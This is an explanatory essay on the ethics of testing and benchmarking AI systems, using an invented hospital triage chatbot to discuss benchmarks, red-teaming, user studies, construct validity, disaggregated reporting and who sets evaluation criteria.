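# The Ethics of Testing and Benchmarking AI Systems

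## What AI evaluation is and why testing has an ethics of its own

AI evaluation is any organised attempt to find out how an AI system behaves or what it can do. Developers evaluate their models while building them and again before release, organisations that plan to use a model test whether it suits their purpose, and regulators use the results for their own purposes. The ethics of evaluation covers how these tests are carried out and what follows from them: what the testers measure, who decides that, who bears the risk, what the public is told and what a good score allows people to do. Much of AI ethics concerns products in use, but testing starts earlier, involves people who may never become customers, and can go wrong even when the product turns out well.

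In an invented example, a hospital group plans to give its patients a chatbot that answers questions about symptoms and advises them whether to stay at home, see a doctor or call an ambulance. It will buy the chatbot from a developer, which built it on a large language model, a program that has learned to produce text by training on huge amounts of it. Real hospitals are doing much the same thing. Hartford HealthCare, a health system in Connecticut, has launched PatientGPT, which explains laboratory results and answers questions from the patient's own medical record, according to the American Hospital Association's *Hartford HealthCare Embraces AI with PatientGPT* (2026). Sutter Health in California and Reid Health in Indiana and Ohio have introduced a chatbot called Emmie. The Miami Herald's *Hospitals Are Deploying AI Chatbots. Doctors Are Divided* reports that doctors disagree about this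 development.

### The main kinds of test

Any division of the field is partly a matter of convenience. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (2025) distinguishes six research traditions and places some papers in more than one. Five kinds of test matter for the invented hospital group.

The easiest evidence to obtain is a benchmark score. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, or metric, that turns a system's answers into a number so that people can compare systems. In medicine, the items often come from licensing examinations. The usual metric for an examination is the share of correct answers, but a hospital could reasonably prefer one that penalizes a missed heart attack far more than an unnecessary ambulance call. The same answers would then produce a different number, and perhaps change which system scored highest. A leaderboard is a public ranking of systems by score.

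Scores also depend on the prompts, tools, time and computing budget that the system gets. Manheim, in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid*, adds the exact version of the model and its "temperature", a setting that controls how random its choice of words is. Even when testers hold all of this constant, a language model may answer the same question differently on different runs. A buyer can look for details of the test setup in the system card, the document in which a developer reports its tests of a model at release. But the developer is describing its own product, and usually the general model rather than the chatbot a hospital will install.

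Red-teaming means trying to make a system fail or behave harmfully in order to find its weaknesses. A red team at the hospital might pose as a patient who wants to know the lethal dose of a painkiller, or describe a heart attack as if it were indigestion. Such exchanges typically have no answer key, as *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* points out, so people have to judge what counts as a failure. A successful red team shows that a failure is possible, but not how often ordinary patients would run into it.

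The hospital needs a study with human users for that, and *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) gives a good reason to run one. The researchers recruited 1,298 people in the United Kingdom and asked them to assess medical scenarios as if they were facing them at home. Three groups consulted a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever it normally would, mostly internet search or its own knowledge. When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, less often than the control group. Using a model made no significant difference to how well people chose what to do next, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

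The transcripts suggest why. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the user's first message left out information the model needed, and users did not always follow correct suggestions. Scores on exam questions about the same conditions were a poor guide to how well people would do with the models. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while its human users scored below 20%. Simulating patients with language models did not predict the human results well either. All three models are now old, and the percentages may not hold for a chatbot that a hospital would buy today. But the hospital could not determine from a newer model's exam score whether the problem has gone away.

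In a live trial, the system serves people with real needs on a limited scale. PatientGPT began as a test version for a limited number of adult patients, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Hartford HealthCare, K Health launch PatientGPT*. Utah has gone further by allowing several companies to pilot AI prescribing (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*). The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) draws a comparison with drug development, where studies move step by step towards realistic conditions before a product reaches the market.

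Tests for dangerous capabilities check whether a model could help a person do grave harm, for instance by making a biological weapon. The hospital group is unlikely to think of this, but the developer of the underlying model should, since a model that can discuss infections with patients contains a good deal of information about pathogens. Red-teaming alone is not enough, according to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), because it ends as soon as harmful content appears, without testing whether a person could act on that content or could have got as far with a web search. The test should measure uplift, the improvement over what people could already do. This requires comparing people who have the system with people who don't, as Bean and colleagues did. The lack of uplift that was disappointing in their study would be the desired result in a study of weapons.

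### Who has something at stake

The developer of the hypothetical chatbot needs to find its failures in order to fix them, but also needs to sell it. Manheim notes that developers use some benchmarks for "hill-climbing", which means repeatedly adjusting a model to raise its score, and that these benchmarks are then useless for demonstrating the model's abilities. The hospital group, as the buyer, wants to know whether the chatbot suits its patients. A regulator wants evidence that it can compare across products, and patients will have to live with the consequences of the chatbot's advice.

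The people who supply the test are easier to forget. Test workers write the hostile prompts and grade the answers, and the work can be unpleasant. *A Conceptual Framework for Ethical Evaluation of Machine Learning Systems* (Gupta, Hullman and Subramonyam, 2024) quotes Google's guidance that labelling output "necessarily involves looking at troubling and potentially harmful text or images". Former patients also have a stake if the hospital builds test items from the messages they sent to its nurses.

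A test can also affect outsiders, meaning people or organisations that haven't agreed to take part. If a live trial of a chatbot sends too many anxious patients to the emergency department, a patient with a broken hip who has never heard of the chatbot waits longer. Other drivers were outsiders when Tesla tested its automated driving system on public roads. Gupta and colleagues record the system's involvement in several fatal crashes during training and testing.

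### Responsible AI and the test itself

Responsible AI is the usual name for research and company practice that tries to make AI systems follow ethical principles such as fairness, privacy and accountability. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (Smith, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical list of principles, which includes benefiting society, avoiding unfair bias, being safe, and being accountable to people through documentation and recourse. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) collected 791 measures of such principles from 257 computing articles. About 90% concerned fairness, transparency, privacy or trust, and most assessed the model or its output. *Ethics Testing* (2026) proposes making the search for harmful output a branch of software testing.

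All of this tests whether a system is ethical. Whether the testing itself is ethical is a separate question, and Gupta and colleagues complain that research on Responsible AI often covers only the harms of the released system, not those that occur during development. Smith and colleagues are a partial exception, since they treat model evaluation as one of six stages in a system's life and discuss the biases that evaluation choices introduce. The same principle raises different questions when applied to a system and to its testing. For privacy, the question about a finished chatbot is whether one patient's record can turn up in another patient's conversation, while the question about the test is whether the hospital had permission to turn a patient's message into a test item. Likewise, a chatbot may advise all groups equally well even though the hospital tested it unfairly, by trying the early,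 worse versions only on patients at its poorest clinic.

Suppose the invented chatbot, once finished, satisfies every principle on the list, but the hospital group got it to that standard by connecting early versions to its night-time advice line without telling the callers. The group wronged those callers, even the ones who came to no harm, because it risked their health without giving them a say. Inspecting the finished chatbot would not reveal this. In the reverse case, the group tests the chatbot with an independent committee's approval, on paid volunteers who know what they are taking part in, and finds that it often misses emergencies in patients who write in a second language. The management launches it anyway, and it fails patients every day, even though the test itself wronged nobody.

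Something close to the advice-line story happened at Koko, an online mental-health service. In January 2023 its co-founder Rob Morris disclosed that Koko had used GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, to provide support to about 4,000 people. He said the AI-generated messages earned higher ratings than those humans wrote alone, but the support "didn't work" once people learned that a machine was involved. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *Mental Health Startup Criticized for AI Use* reports that he believed the experiment was exempt from the rules on informed consent, and Gizmodo reports his reply that the messages carried a notice of Koko Bot's involvement.

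It is still unclear how much the users understood. The bioethicist Arthur Caplan said that if they had not known or consented, "this was highly unethical." *Hidden Use of ChatGPT in Online Mental Health Counseling Raises Ethical Concerns* reports his view that people with mental-health problems require clear consent, and that he would have wanted an independent committee to review the plan. High ratings for the messages do not answer his objection, which was to how Koko might have enrolled people.

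### Harm from the test and harm from the result

Evaluation matters morally because it can hurt people while it runs, and careful preparation does not always prevent this. Gupta and colleagues recount that Microsoft ran user studies and stress tests on its chatbot Tay before putting it on Twitter in 2016, and expected to learn more from the live test. People then exploited a weakness that the earlier tests had missed, Tay produced offensive words and images, and it was offline within 24 hours. Gupta and colleagues propose that teams choose an evaluation by weighing the information they expect to gain against the expected harm and the cost.

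Evaluation also matters because its results influence spending, trust and decisions about release. Hughes (2026), in *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line*, reports that the North Carolina institute is extending an AI voice agent to all eight of its locations after a pilot in which the share of calls going directly to triage nurses fell by nearly two-thirds. That figure measures where calls went and does not by itself show that callers got the right help. This is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure.

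In 2025, several developers of the most capable models added safeguards to new releases because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also counts 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks that year. Such frameworks often contain deployment thresholds, which set in advance which test results permit, restrict or block release. Under Meta's framework, a model in the "high" risk tier is not released.

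Errors in either direction therefore harm people. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) links overestimates of a system to hasty deployment and over-reliance, and underestimates to complacency, too little investment in safety and missed benefits. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) argues that benchmarks can also lend legitimacy to systems that do not deserve it. Results that change nobody's conduct are also a problem. Manheim observes that such information is, in a formal sense, worthless. If the invented hospital group has already decided to launch regardless of what the trial shows, the trial exposes its patients to risk for no purpose.

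### The duty to test

A hospital that avoids testing chatbots out of caution does not make its patients safer, because people already use them for health advice. About 32% of American adults do so, according to a poll that the American Hospital Association cites. KFF Health News' *Hospitals Look To Chatbots To Serve Current Patients, Attract New Ones* reports OpenAI's figure that more than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT about health care, some of them about symptoms that would normally prompt an emergency call. A hospital that studies how its patients fare with such tools can at least warn them. These figures don't show that the hospital should launch its own chatbot, but not knowing how patients fare can harm them whether it launches one or not.

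Inadequate testing also harms people. Gupta and colleagues cite a review of 130 medical AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration, which found that 93 of them, including 54 high-risk devices, had not been assessed at more than one site. If a device works less well for patients unlike those at the test site, those patients find out during their own treatment.

In January 2012, Facebook varied the feeds of more than 600,000 users for one week, without their knowledge, to study the effect on their emotions. Many people were indignant. Some defenders answered that the critics suffered from an "A/B illusion", in which people condemn a company for comparing two policies when nobody knows which is better, yet accept it when the company imposes one of them on everybody. The argument is persuasive in the hospital group's case. Launching the chatbot for all patients at once may look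 like ordinary business, while giving it to half of them for a month looks like an experiment, but the full launch exposes more people and the hospital learns less from it. However, the argument does not remove the need for consent. Being free to impose either policy openly does not entitle a company to enrol people in an experiment secretly, and it is doubtful that a company may impose an unproven source of medical advice at all.

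The better objection to a duty to test is that a poor test may be worse than none. A hospital that would never launch an untested chatbot might launch one because it scored well on an examination, and Bean and colleagues have shown that such a score can reveal little about patients' use of the chatbot. Manheim grants that trusting evaluations blindly is as much a failure as ignoring them, but holds that even a bad evaluation gives some information to people who understand what it measured. This defense depends on that understanding, so the duty is to run a test that can answer the question at hand and to claim no more than the result supports.

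The hospital group faces its decisions in roughly this order. It has to decide what good advice is, how to measure it, and who has a say in that. It then needs an evaluator who is free to report bad news, and fair terms for the workers, volunteers and patients the test relies on. Before any risky test runs, someone must judge whether the knowledge it is likely to produce justifies the danger, including the danger to outsiders. After the test, the evaluator has to score and compare the answers fairly and decide what to disclose. The hospital can decide whether to switch the chatbot on only after these steps.

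## Choosing what to measure

The hypothetical hospital group wants a chatbot that is "safe" and "good at medicine", but nobody can measure either quality directly. Before testing starts, someone has to define those words, write test items that fit the definitions, and decide how to score the chatbot's answers. Each step requires a judgement about what matters. The people who make these judgements often think of them as technical details, and a manager who sees only the score cannot tell what they decided.

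### From a word to a number

Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues point out in *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (2022) that "Is this a good model?" is an incomplete question. They compare it to asking whether a glass is good. A parent choosing a glass for a toddler wants one that won't break, while someone pouring wine for their boss wants one that impresses.

The hospital therefore has to start by defining "safe." It might mean that the chatbot never tells a patient with an emergency to stay at home. A chatbot that sent everybody to the emergency department would meet that definition but be useless. The hospital could add that the chatbot must not alarm healthy people, but it would then have to decide how many needless ambulance calls to accept to avoid one missed heart attack. Doctors can estimate how much harm each kind of mistake does, but medical facts alone don't determine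 how to trade one against the other.

Suppose the hospital decides to measure whether a chatbot "recommends the right level of care" and now needs test cases. Examination questions are easy to get and come with agreed answers, but an examiner has already picked out the relevant facts, which patients rarely do. The hospital also has to choose the mix of cases. A test that copies the complaints its nurses usually hear will include many colds and sore backs but few cases of meningitis, while one filled with dangerous conditions will reveal little about how the chatbots would perform on an ordinary evening. Both choices are defensible, and they could rank different chatbots first.

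Someone then has to write the answer key. Doctors sometimes disagree about whether a patient needs an ambulance, and a key that records only the majority view omits their disagreement. Choosing a metric also requires judgement. Hutchinson and colleagues examined 200 papers from leading conferences on computer vision, medical imaging and language processing, and found that most of the common metrics were rather insensitive to the kind of error a system made. A hospital that only counts right answers is, intentionally or not, giving a false alarm the same weight as a missed emergency.

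In *Valuation Pipelines in AI*, the bioethicist Ricky Mouser (2025) studies how AI researchers choose among competing families of fairness metrics. Each family reflects a different idea of fairness. One may require equal opportunity, for example, and another equal outcomes. Mouser is struck by how little time researchers spend on the choice. Most take whichever metric the popular papers use. Once they agree on a metric and their scores improve, they can easily suppose that they also agree about fairness.

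### What makes a measure valid

Psychologists call an abstract quality that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or anxiety, a construct. Construct validity, or how far a test measures what it is said to measure, takes its name from this. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters: Construct Validity in Large Language Model Benchmarks*, define it in terms of claims: how far does a score support a claim about the quality in question? (Andrew Bean also led the study of chatbot users described earlier. The paper by Rismani and colleagues with almost the same title is a separate work.)

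Under this definition, a benchmark can be valid for one claim and not for another. GSM8K, one of the best-known tests of language models, is a set of school mathematics word problems. Bean, Kearns and colleagues consider it generally valid as a measure of school mathematics. They are more cautious about treating a high score as evidence of general logical reasoning, because the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic.

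A high score can be genuine and still mislead. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that detected collapsed lungs in X-ray images with high accuracy. Most of the images of collapsed lungs also showed a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition, and the model had learned to find the drain. Its performance fell by more than 20% when researchers removed the images with drains. The model therefore worked best on patients who had already been diagnosed and did not need it.

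Since nobody can compare a score with the quality itself, testers have to collect indirect evidence. They can check whether the items cover every important part of the quality (content validity). An exam for a hospital that treats children lacks content validity if it has no questions about children. Testers can also check whether the test resembles real conditions (ecological validity) and whether its results predict later performance (predictive validity). The medical questions in Bean's earlier study were weak in both respects, since models that answered them well were often of little help to the people using them.

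Testers can also compare a measure's scores with those of other measures. A good measure should agree with other measures of the same quality (convergent validity) and should not agree too closely with measures of something else (discriminant validity). Eriksson and colleagues report a finding that many popular safety benchmarks correlate strongly with models' general capability. A developer could then raise its safety score by building a more capable model and announce progress on safety that it had not made, which critics call "safetywashing". A more capable model may really be safer in some respects, so the correlation does not prove that a test is bad, but whoever calls the result a safety score should have to show that it measures safety.

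### The comparison with IQ tests

For more than a century, psychologists have debated how to measure human intelligence, and *Making Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li, 2023) argues that people who build benchmarks can learn from that debate. The paper treats intelligence as a "thick" concept, one that both describes and evaluates. Calling someone open-minded, for example, describes how they respond to new evidence and also praises them for it. Health is another thick concept, and "safe" seems to be one too. Deciding what falls under a thick concept requires deciding what is worth valuing.

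An intelligence test may contain up to 15 tasks, from vocabulary to repeating a string of digits, and people who do well on one tend to do well on the rest. Charles Spearman estimated a common factor behind the scores, known as *g*, and some psychologists now propose to study *g* to avoid arguing about what "intelligence" means. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li reply that studying *g* does not settle the boundaries of narrower abilities such as working memory, which vary with the set of tests a researcher uses. Nor does it explain why anyone should care about *g*. To show that IQ scores matter, researchers point out that the scores predict health, education and occupation, and they pick those outcomes because people value them.

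AI benchmarks run into the same difficulty. SuperGLUE averages scores on eight language tasks and is meant to measure progress towards "general-purpose language understanding". Critics have objected that the choice of tasks owed more to convenience than to any account of what understanding a language involves. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li prefer the approach of HELM, the Holistic Evaluation of Language Models. HELM applies several metrics to each of a set of uses selected as socially important, and states openly that the selection is incomplete and reflects values. It shows that a working benchmark can declare the values behind it.

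IQ tests also show how using a measure can help cause the results it predicts. If a school gives fewer resources to children with low scores, those children will probably achieve less, and the test will seem to have predicted this. Similarly, when developers invest in the kinds of model that do well on current benchmarks, the alternatives can fall behind for lack of money and attention, which gives power to whoever sets the benchmarks.

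The comparison with IQ tests is less apt in one respect. A low IQ score could do an injustice to the child who received it, but a bad benchmark puts at risk the people the model will serve, not the model itself. This difference hardly weakens the case for stating values openly, because those people usually play no part in the test and their interests are easier to overlook.

Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li hold that values should inform the choice of tasks and the standard of evidence, but that only considerations of truth should count after that. On this view, testers may not adjust the findings to suit their values. The invented hospital may want stronger evidence about strokes than about sore throats because strokes matter more to it, but it may not drop the stroke questions because the chatbot got them wrong.

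### What reviews of benchmarks have found

*BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) was the most systematic inspection of benchmarks that year. It scored 24 benchmarks from 0 to 15 against 46 good practices in design, code, documentation and maintenance. MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge across many subjects, came last with 5.5. GPQA, another popular benchmark, scored 11.0, and developers were reporting results on both without mentioning the difference in quality. For 14 of the 24, the makers had neither repeated their runs nor reported how uncertain the results were. Reuel and colleagues did not try to judge construct validity, which they thought would take experts in each subject, so a benchmark with tidy code and good documentation could score well and still measure the wrong thing.

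Bean, Kearns and colleagues took up the question a year later. They began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, nearly all the relevant ones published from 2020 to 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and screening by a language model cut them to 522. Twenty-nine experts read those and kept 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark for language models. For each one, a reviewer recorded what quality the benchmark was meant to measure, how its makers defined it, where the items came from, how they scored the answers and what evidence of validity they gave.

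Most of the articles (78.2%) defined the quality they measured, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of these definitions to be contested, with "harmlessness" a typical example. *The Benchmark Trap* observes that, counting the articles with no definition, more than half of the benchmarks lacked an agreed account of what they measured. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. About 12% took all their items from readily available data, and another 27% took some from it. Only 16.0% of the articles used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results, and 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark was valid.

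Convenient material can distort a test in ways that are hard to notice. Bean, Kearns and colleagues cite AIME, a mathematics examination that students sit without calculators. The examiners choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's success on these questions would not predict how well it handles larger numbers. Medical examinations may have a similar weakness, because examiners normally write each case so that one answer is clearly best, while a real patient's case may not have one.

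The review ends with eight recommendations:

- Define the quality precisely and say what the definition leaves out.
- Prevent unrelated abilities from affecting the score.
- Choose items that represent the whole task.
- Explain the limitations of any reused material.
- Prepare for contamination, the presence of test items in a system's training data.
- Use statistics when comparing models.
- Analyse the errors.
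- Justify the claim that the benchmark measures the quality.

Some of this would take the invented hospital very little effort. If its test required a rigid answer format, for instance, a chatbot could lose marks for sound advice laid out the wrong way. Repeating a few questions without the format requirement would reveal the problem. Reading the wrong answers would show whether the chatbot fails on rare diseases or on vaguely worded messages, which would need different remedies.

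The percentages are approximate. One expert was mainly responsible for each article, and on the 46 articles that two people reviewed, their agreement was only moderate (0.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). The review also omits benchmarks that companies publish outside the conferences. More importantly, the reviewers examined what the makers had written and did not rerun the benchmarks. A benchmark without a written justification may still measure its target well, and some of the written justifications may be poor. The review shows that a buyer can often find no evidence of validity, which is a good reason not to rely on the score alone.

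Eriksson and colleagues, who work at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre but wrote in their own names, reviewed about 100 publications from 2014 to 2024 that criticize benchmarks. They sorted the criticisms into nine groups:

- poor collection and documentation of data
- weak construct validity
- neglect of the social context
- a narrow range of subjects and languages
- commercial motives
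- gaming
- benchmarks that become standard through citation instead of merit
- tests that models outgrow
- dangers that nobody has thought to test for

Some of the critics' examples concern morality. One group of researchers objected to using posts from a Reddit forum, where people ask whether they have behaved badly, as a stand-in for ethics. Others examined four fairness benchmarks and found that none properly defined what it measured, leaving terms such as "stereotype" unclear.

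Because Eriksson and colleagues deliberately collected criticism, their review cannot show how common each fault is. It is valuable because researchers in disciplines from cybersecurity to ethnography arrived at similar complaints. Its conclusion is also meant for regulators, who have begun to depend on benchmarks. Under the European Union's AI Act, benchmarks help determine which general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk". Eriksson and colleagues argue that benchmarks are not yet fit to be the main basis for such decisions. They want a standard way to judge whether a benchmark deserves trust, though they do not think everyone must use the same benchmarks.

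Researchers have since tried to supply one. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) proposes analyzing language models' results with formal models from measurement theory, which psychologists use to check and refine their tests. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts convergent and discriminant validity to examine 56 benchmarks. With methods like these, the hospital could check whether two "medical safety" benchmarks measure the same thing, but not whether that thing is what its patients need.

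### One average and two groups of patients

Suppose a hospital group tests its chatbot on 900 questions in English and 100 in other languages. The chatbot answers 95% of the English questions correctly and 60% of the others. That makes 855 plus 60 correct answers out of 1,000, or 91.5%. This figure accurately describes the test, but if 40% of the group's patients use other languages, the expected accuracy across all patients is 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 60%, or 81%.

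The gap comes entirely from the mix of questions. Whoever compiled the test may have used mostly English questions only because English material is much easier to find. Eriksson and colleagues cite studies showing that safety evaluations are almost exclusively in English. On this test, a gain of one percentage point in English raises the total nine times as much as the same gain in the other languages, so a developer who wanted a better headline figure would work on English, where the chatbot is already good.

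The chatbot does better for English-speaking patients than 91.5% suggests, so they have little to complain about. Reporting only that average wrongs patients who use other languages. They would get wrong answers to four questions in ten, eight times the rate in English, but managers who had seen only the average would have no reason to offer them an interpreter or a nurse instead. Some would be harmed, and even those who weren't would have a grievance, because the hospital had measured the risk to them and then obscured it by averaging the results. Publishing 91.5% by itself was misleading if the testers knew who the patients were, and careless if they never asked.

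The 81% is a better forecast of how many wrong answers the hospital should expect, though it assumes that the chatbot does as well in real conversations as on test questions. It still doesn't describe either group's experience well. A chatbot that was right 81% of the time in every language would have the same average, but patients' experiences would be quite different. The hospital should report the 95% and the 60% side by side, with the share of patients in each group. It should also add questions in the other languages, because the 60% is based on only 100 of them and is the less certain figure.

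### Can a benchmark show that a system is ethical?

LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, argue that a benchmark cannot measure morality, even if it can measure medical knowledge. A benchmark needs a ground truth, a set of correct answers to compare with the system's own, and they deny that anyone can provide one for ethics.

LaCroix and Luccioni first consider moral dilemmas, which some researchers have proposed as test items. In the best-known one, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it to a track where it will kill one. In another version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a person off a footbridge in front of it. Most people say they would divert the trolley but would not push the person. Some utilitarians, who judge actions by their consequences, would act in both cases, while a follower of Kant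 would refuse at least to push the person, because that treats someone as a mere means. Philosophers invented these cases to bring out such conflicts. LaCroix and Luccioni argue that the dilemmas have no right answer by design, so a tester who marks one option as correct has misunderstood them.

Surveys do not solve the problem, because they record what people say they would prefer, and it does not follow that a machine ought to act that way. The Moral Machine, an online game, asked people whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident, for instance the young or the old, passengers or pedestrians. If a tester scored a car by how often it agreed with the average response, a high score would show only that the car agreed with the people who had played the game.

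To do better, the tester would need to know the moral truth. This assumes that there are moral facts, a view called moral realism, and that people can discover them. Philosophers have long disputed both assumptions. Some hold that moral statements express attitudes and are neither true nor false, while others hold that they are all false. Without trying to settle the dispute, LaCroix and Luccioni say that if realism is false, there is nothing to measure against, and that even if it is true, the world contains too many rare situations for any set of test items to represent.

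The objections to dilemmas and surveys are convincing, but "impossible" is too strong. The dispute about realism shows that the makers of an ethics benchmark have assumed something they cannot prove, but the assumption could still be true. The argument from rare situations also applies to medicine, where no examination covers every possible patient. People still test medical knowledge, while accepting that a good result does not guarantee good decisions in every case. Rare failures may well be worse when they are moral ones, as LaCroix and Luccioni suggest, but that is a reason to interpret test results more cautiously.

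A more practical reply is that testers can check narrow norms if someone states them. The invented hospital could require its chatbot to tell anyone who describes the signs of a stroke to call an ambulance, never to reveal one patient's record to another, and to admit to being a machine when a patient asks. A tester can check each rule without a theory of morality. LaCroix and Luccioni come close to accepting this. They would like researchers to speak of values instead of ethics and to make claims such as "Model M aligns with the set of values, V, in context, C". The remaining dispute is mostly about what testers may call the result. A pass shows that the chatbot followed the hospital's rules, but the hospital still has to justify them.

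Narrow norms are also harder to write for harder moral questions. Suppose an elderly man describes chest pain and says he does not want to go to the hospital again. The chatbot might urge him to call an ambulance, accept his wish or ask what he is afraid of, and experienced doctors could disagree about which is best. To write a rule precise enough for a tester to mark, the hospital has to settle that disagreement itself. Tests of this kind therefore work best where people already agree. A chatbot that breaks the agreed rules is unfit, but keeping them does not show that it can handle the harder cases.

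### Fairness without a ranking

*Benchmark suites instead of leaderboards for evaluating AI fairness* (Wang, Hertzmann and Russakovsky, 2024) argues that many complaints about benchmarks are really about leaderboards, and that testers should keep the measurements and drop the ranking.

One example is software that writes captions for images. Some blind and low-vision users would like captions to mention the apparent gender of the people in a picture, because it tells them something about the scene. Transgender and non-binary people may object to a machine guessing their gender at all. One benchmark could reward correct guesses and another could reward making none, but averaging the two scores would hide this conflict from buyers, who need to know about it. Sometimes the conflict is mathematical, as in predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. In most realistic cases, no system can have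 equal error rates for different groups and also give risk scores that mean the same thing for each group.

Wang and colleagues propose benchmark suites, which are curated collections of benchmarks for a particular kind of system and task. Testers report the results of each benchmark separately and don't name an overall winner. A buyer would study the results alongside examples of the system's output, then decide which considerations matter most for its intended use. For example, a buyer choosing a model to help award scholarships would consider whether the scholarship was meant to promote diversity and whether the law required decisions that ignore race. Wang and colleagues would allow a ranking for one specific application if its creators understood the context well and openly stated which values they had prioritized.

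Wang and colleagues admit that existing test suites fall short, partly because their makers collect what is convenient. Several suites test for stereotypes with multiple-choice questions, although a model's choices do not necessarily predict what it will write in open-ended answers. Wang and colleagues also want the makers of a suite to list the harms it does not cover. They would sometimes report each group's judgements separately, instead of taking a majority vote, when people from different groups disagree about whether a sentence is offensive.

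A buyer still has to choose one product, which amounts to ranking them. A long list of scores could even make matters worse, since a salesperson can quote the best one and a manager can find support for a decision they have already made. The proposal does not remove this danger, but it moves the ranking from a distant website to people who know the users and can explain their reasons. The hospital could reduce the danger further by writing down, before it sees any results, which scores it will treat as most important.

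### The hospital's options

The cheapest option for the invented hospital group is to rely on a general medical benchmark. The results already exist and cover many developers' models on the same questions, so the group could reasonably use them to rule out weak candidates. But general benchmarks may have little to do with a hospital's work. Eriksson and colleagues describe a study that compared medical practitioners' stated needs with the available clinical benchmarks. Most of the benchmarks did not meet those needs, and none covered the tasks that practitioners wanted most urgently. Public tests are also more exposed to contamination and gaming.

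A local test could use the hospital's own mix of complaints, ages and languages, and its own advice about when to call an ambulance. Clinicians would have to spend time writing and marking it, and the hospital would need permission to use patients' messages. The test would probably be small, so the results would be less certain. The hospital could compare products only if each developer let it run the same questions on its product. Local staff also overlook things, and nurses who rarely hear from patients who don't speak English may not think to include them.

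The third possibility is to use several measures and report them separately. A general benchmark would serve as a first filter, followed by a local test with results for each language group, separate counts of missed emergencies and needless alarms, and a check of the hospital's stated rules. This is the most expensive option, and the measures may favor different chatbots. One might have the best total while another does almost as well and serves all the language groups about equally. The managers would then have to decide whether slightly better service for the majority justifies much worse service for everybody else, and defend their decision to the patients concerned.

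Running both tests is still the best choice if the hospital can afford it. If it can pay for only one, it should choose the local test, with enough questions in each of its patients' main languages, because a high score on an English-language benchmark would not have revealed the 60%.

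## Deciding who sets the criteria

The hospital group in the example can choose its own measures, but only among chatbots that other people's tests have already shaped. If developers have spent years raising their scores on English-language examinations, the hospital will find few products that do as well in its patients' other languages as they do in English. The people who write popular tests therefore affect patients who have never heard of them and cannot object.

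### Who sets them now

No single body sets the criteria for AI systems. University groups and non-profit institutes publish benchmarks with their research papers, and companies such as Scale AI help build tests of the most advanced models. Government institutes develop tests of dangerous capabilities. Standards agencies, such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), advise on how to run evaluations, and buyers can write tests for their own purposes. Developers also write benchmarks and decide which results to advertise.

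*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) covers 231 benchmarks mentioned in the announcements of 139 models that 11 leading developers released in 2025. Of the people who wrote those benchmarks, 43.9% worked in industry, 39.0% in academia and 0.4% in government. Industry's share was 49.3% for benchmarks that first appeared in 2025, and 64.5% for those of them that Western developers cited. These figures count individual authors, so a company paper with fifty names counts as much as ten university papers with five names each. They therefore show only roughly who does the work, and are even less reliable as a measure of whose tests matter most.

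Developers also differ in which benchmarks they cite. A few, such as the science test GPQA Diamond, were widely used, but 63.2% were used by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in only one release. A buyer comparing two announcements may therefore find few scores to compare. Baack and colleagues conclude that developers use benchmarks largely to tell a story of progress. Their study covers public announcements but not system cards, where developers may report more.

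### How a private test becomes a standard

A benchmark can become a standard without anyone deciding that it should. *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) describes how this usually happens. A team tests its model on whatever dataset is convenient. If the model does well and other researchers cite the paper, later teams have to use the same dataset to show that their models are better. Each new paper that uses the dataset makes it look more trustworthy, whether or not anybody has checked it.

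In the early 1960s, several American laboratories were trying to make computers read handwriting, and each tested its method on its own samples. Two researchers at Bell Labs, Highleyman and Kamentsky, asked 50 people to write out the alphabet and the ten digits, and put the 1,800 characters on punch cards. A method with a published accuracy of 78.4% scored only 19.6% on the new data. Other laboratories wanted copies, and Highleyman mailed them to anyone who paid for reproduction and shipping. He warned that the data was incomplete and that a formal standard would need more thought, but researchers adopted the data anyway.

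DARPA, the US defense research agency, set criteria deliberately. It had cut back its support for AI after the extravagant promises of the 1960s went largely unfulfilled. When funding resumed in 1986, DARPA manager Charles Wayne introduced common tasks with numerical targets, and NIST prepared the test data and did the scoring, so officials no longer had to take researchers' word for their progress. One participant compared the experience to "being in first grade again", yet some laboratories joined without DARPA's money.

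In the third case, a buyer set the criteria. In 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental service, offered $1 million to anyone who could predict its customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own system. More than 50,000 people from 186 countries took part. A team reached the target in 2009, but Netflix never used the winning system, which combined 104 algorithms and was not worth the engineering effort. By then Netflix was also streaming films and cared more about what people watched than how they rated it.

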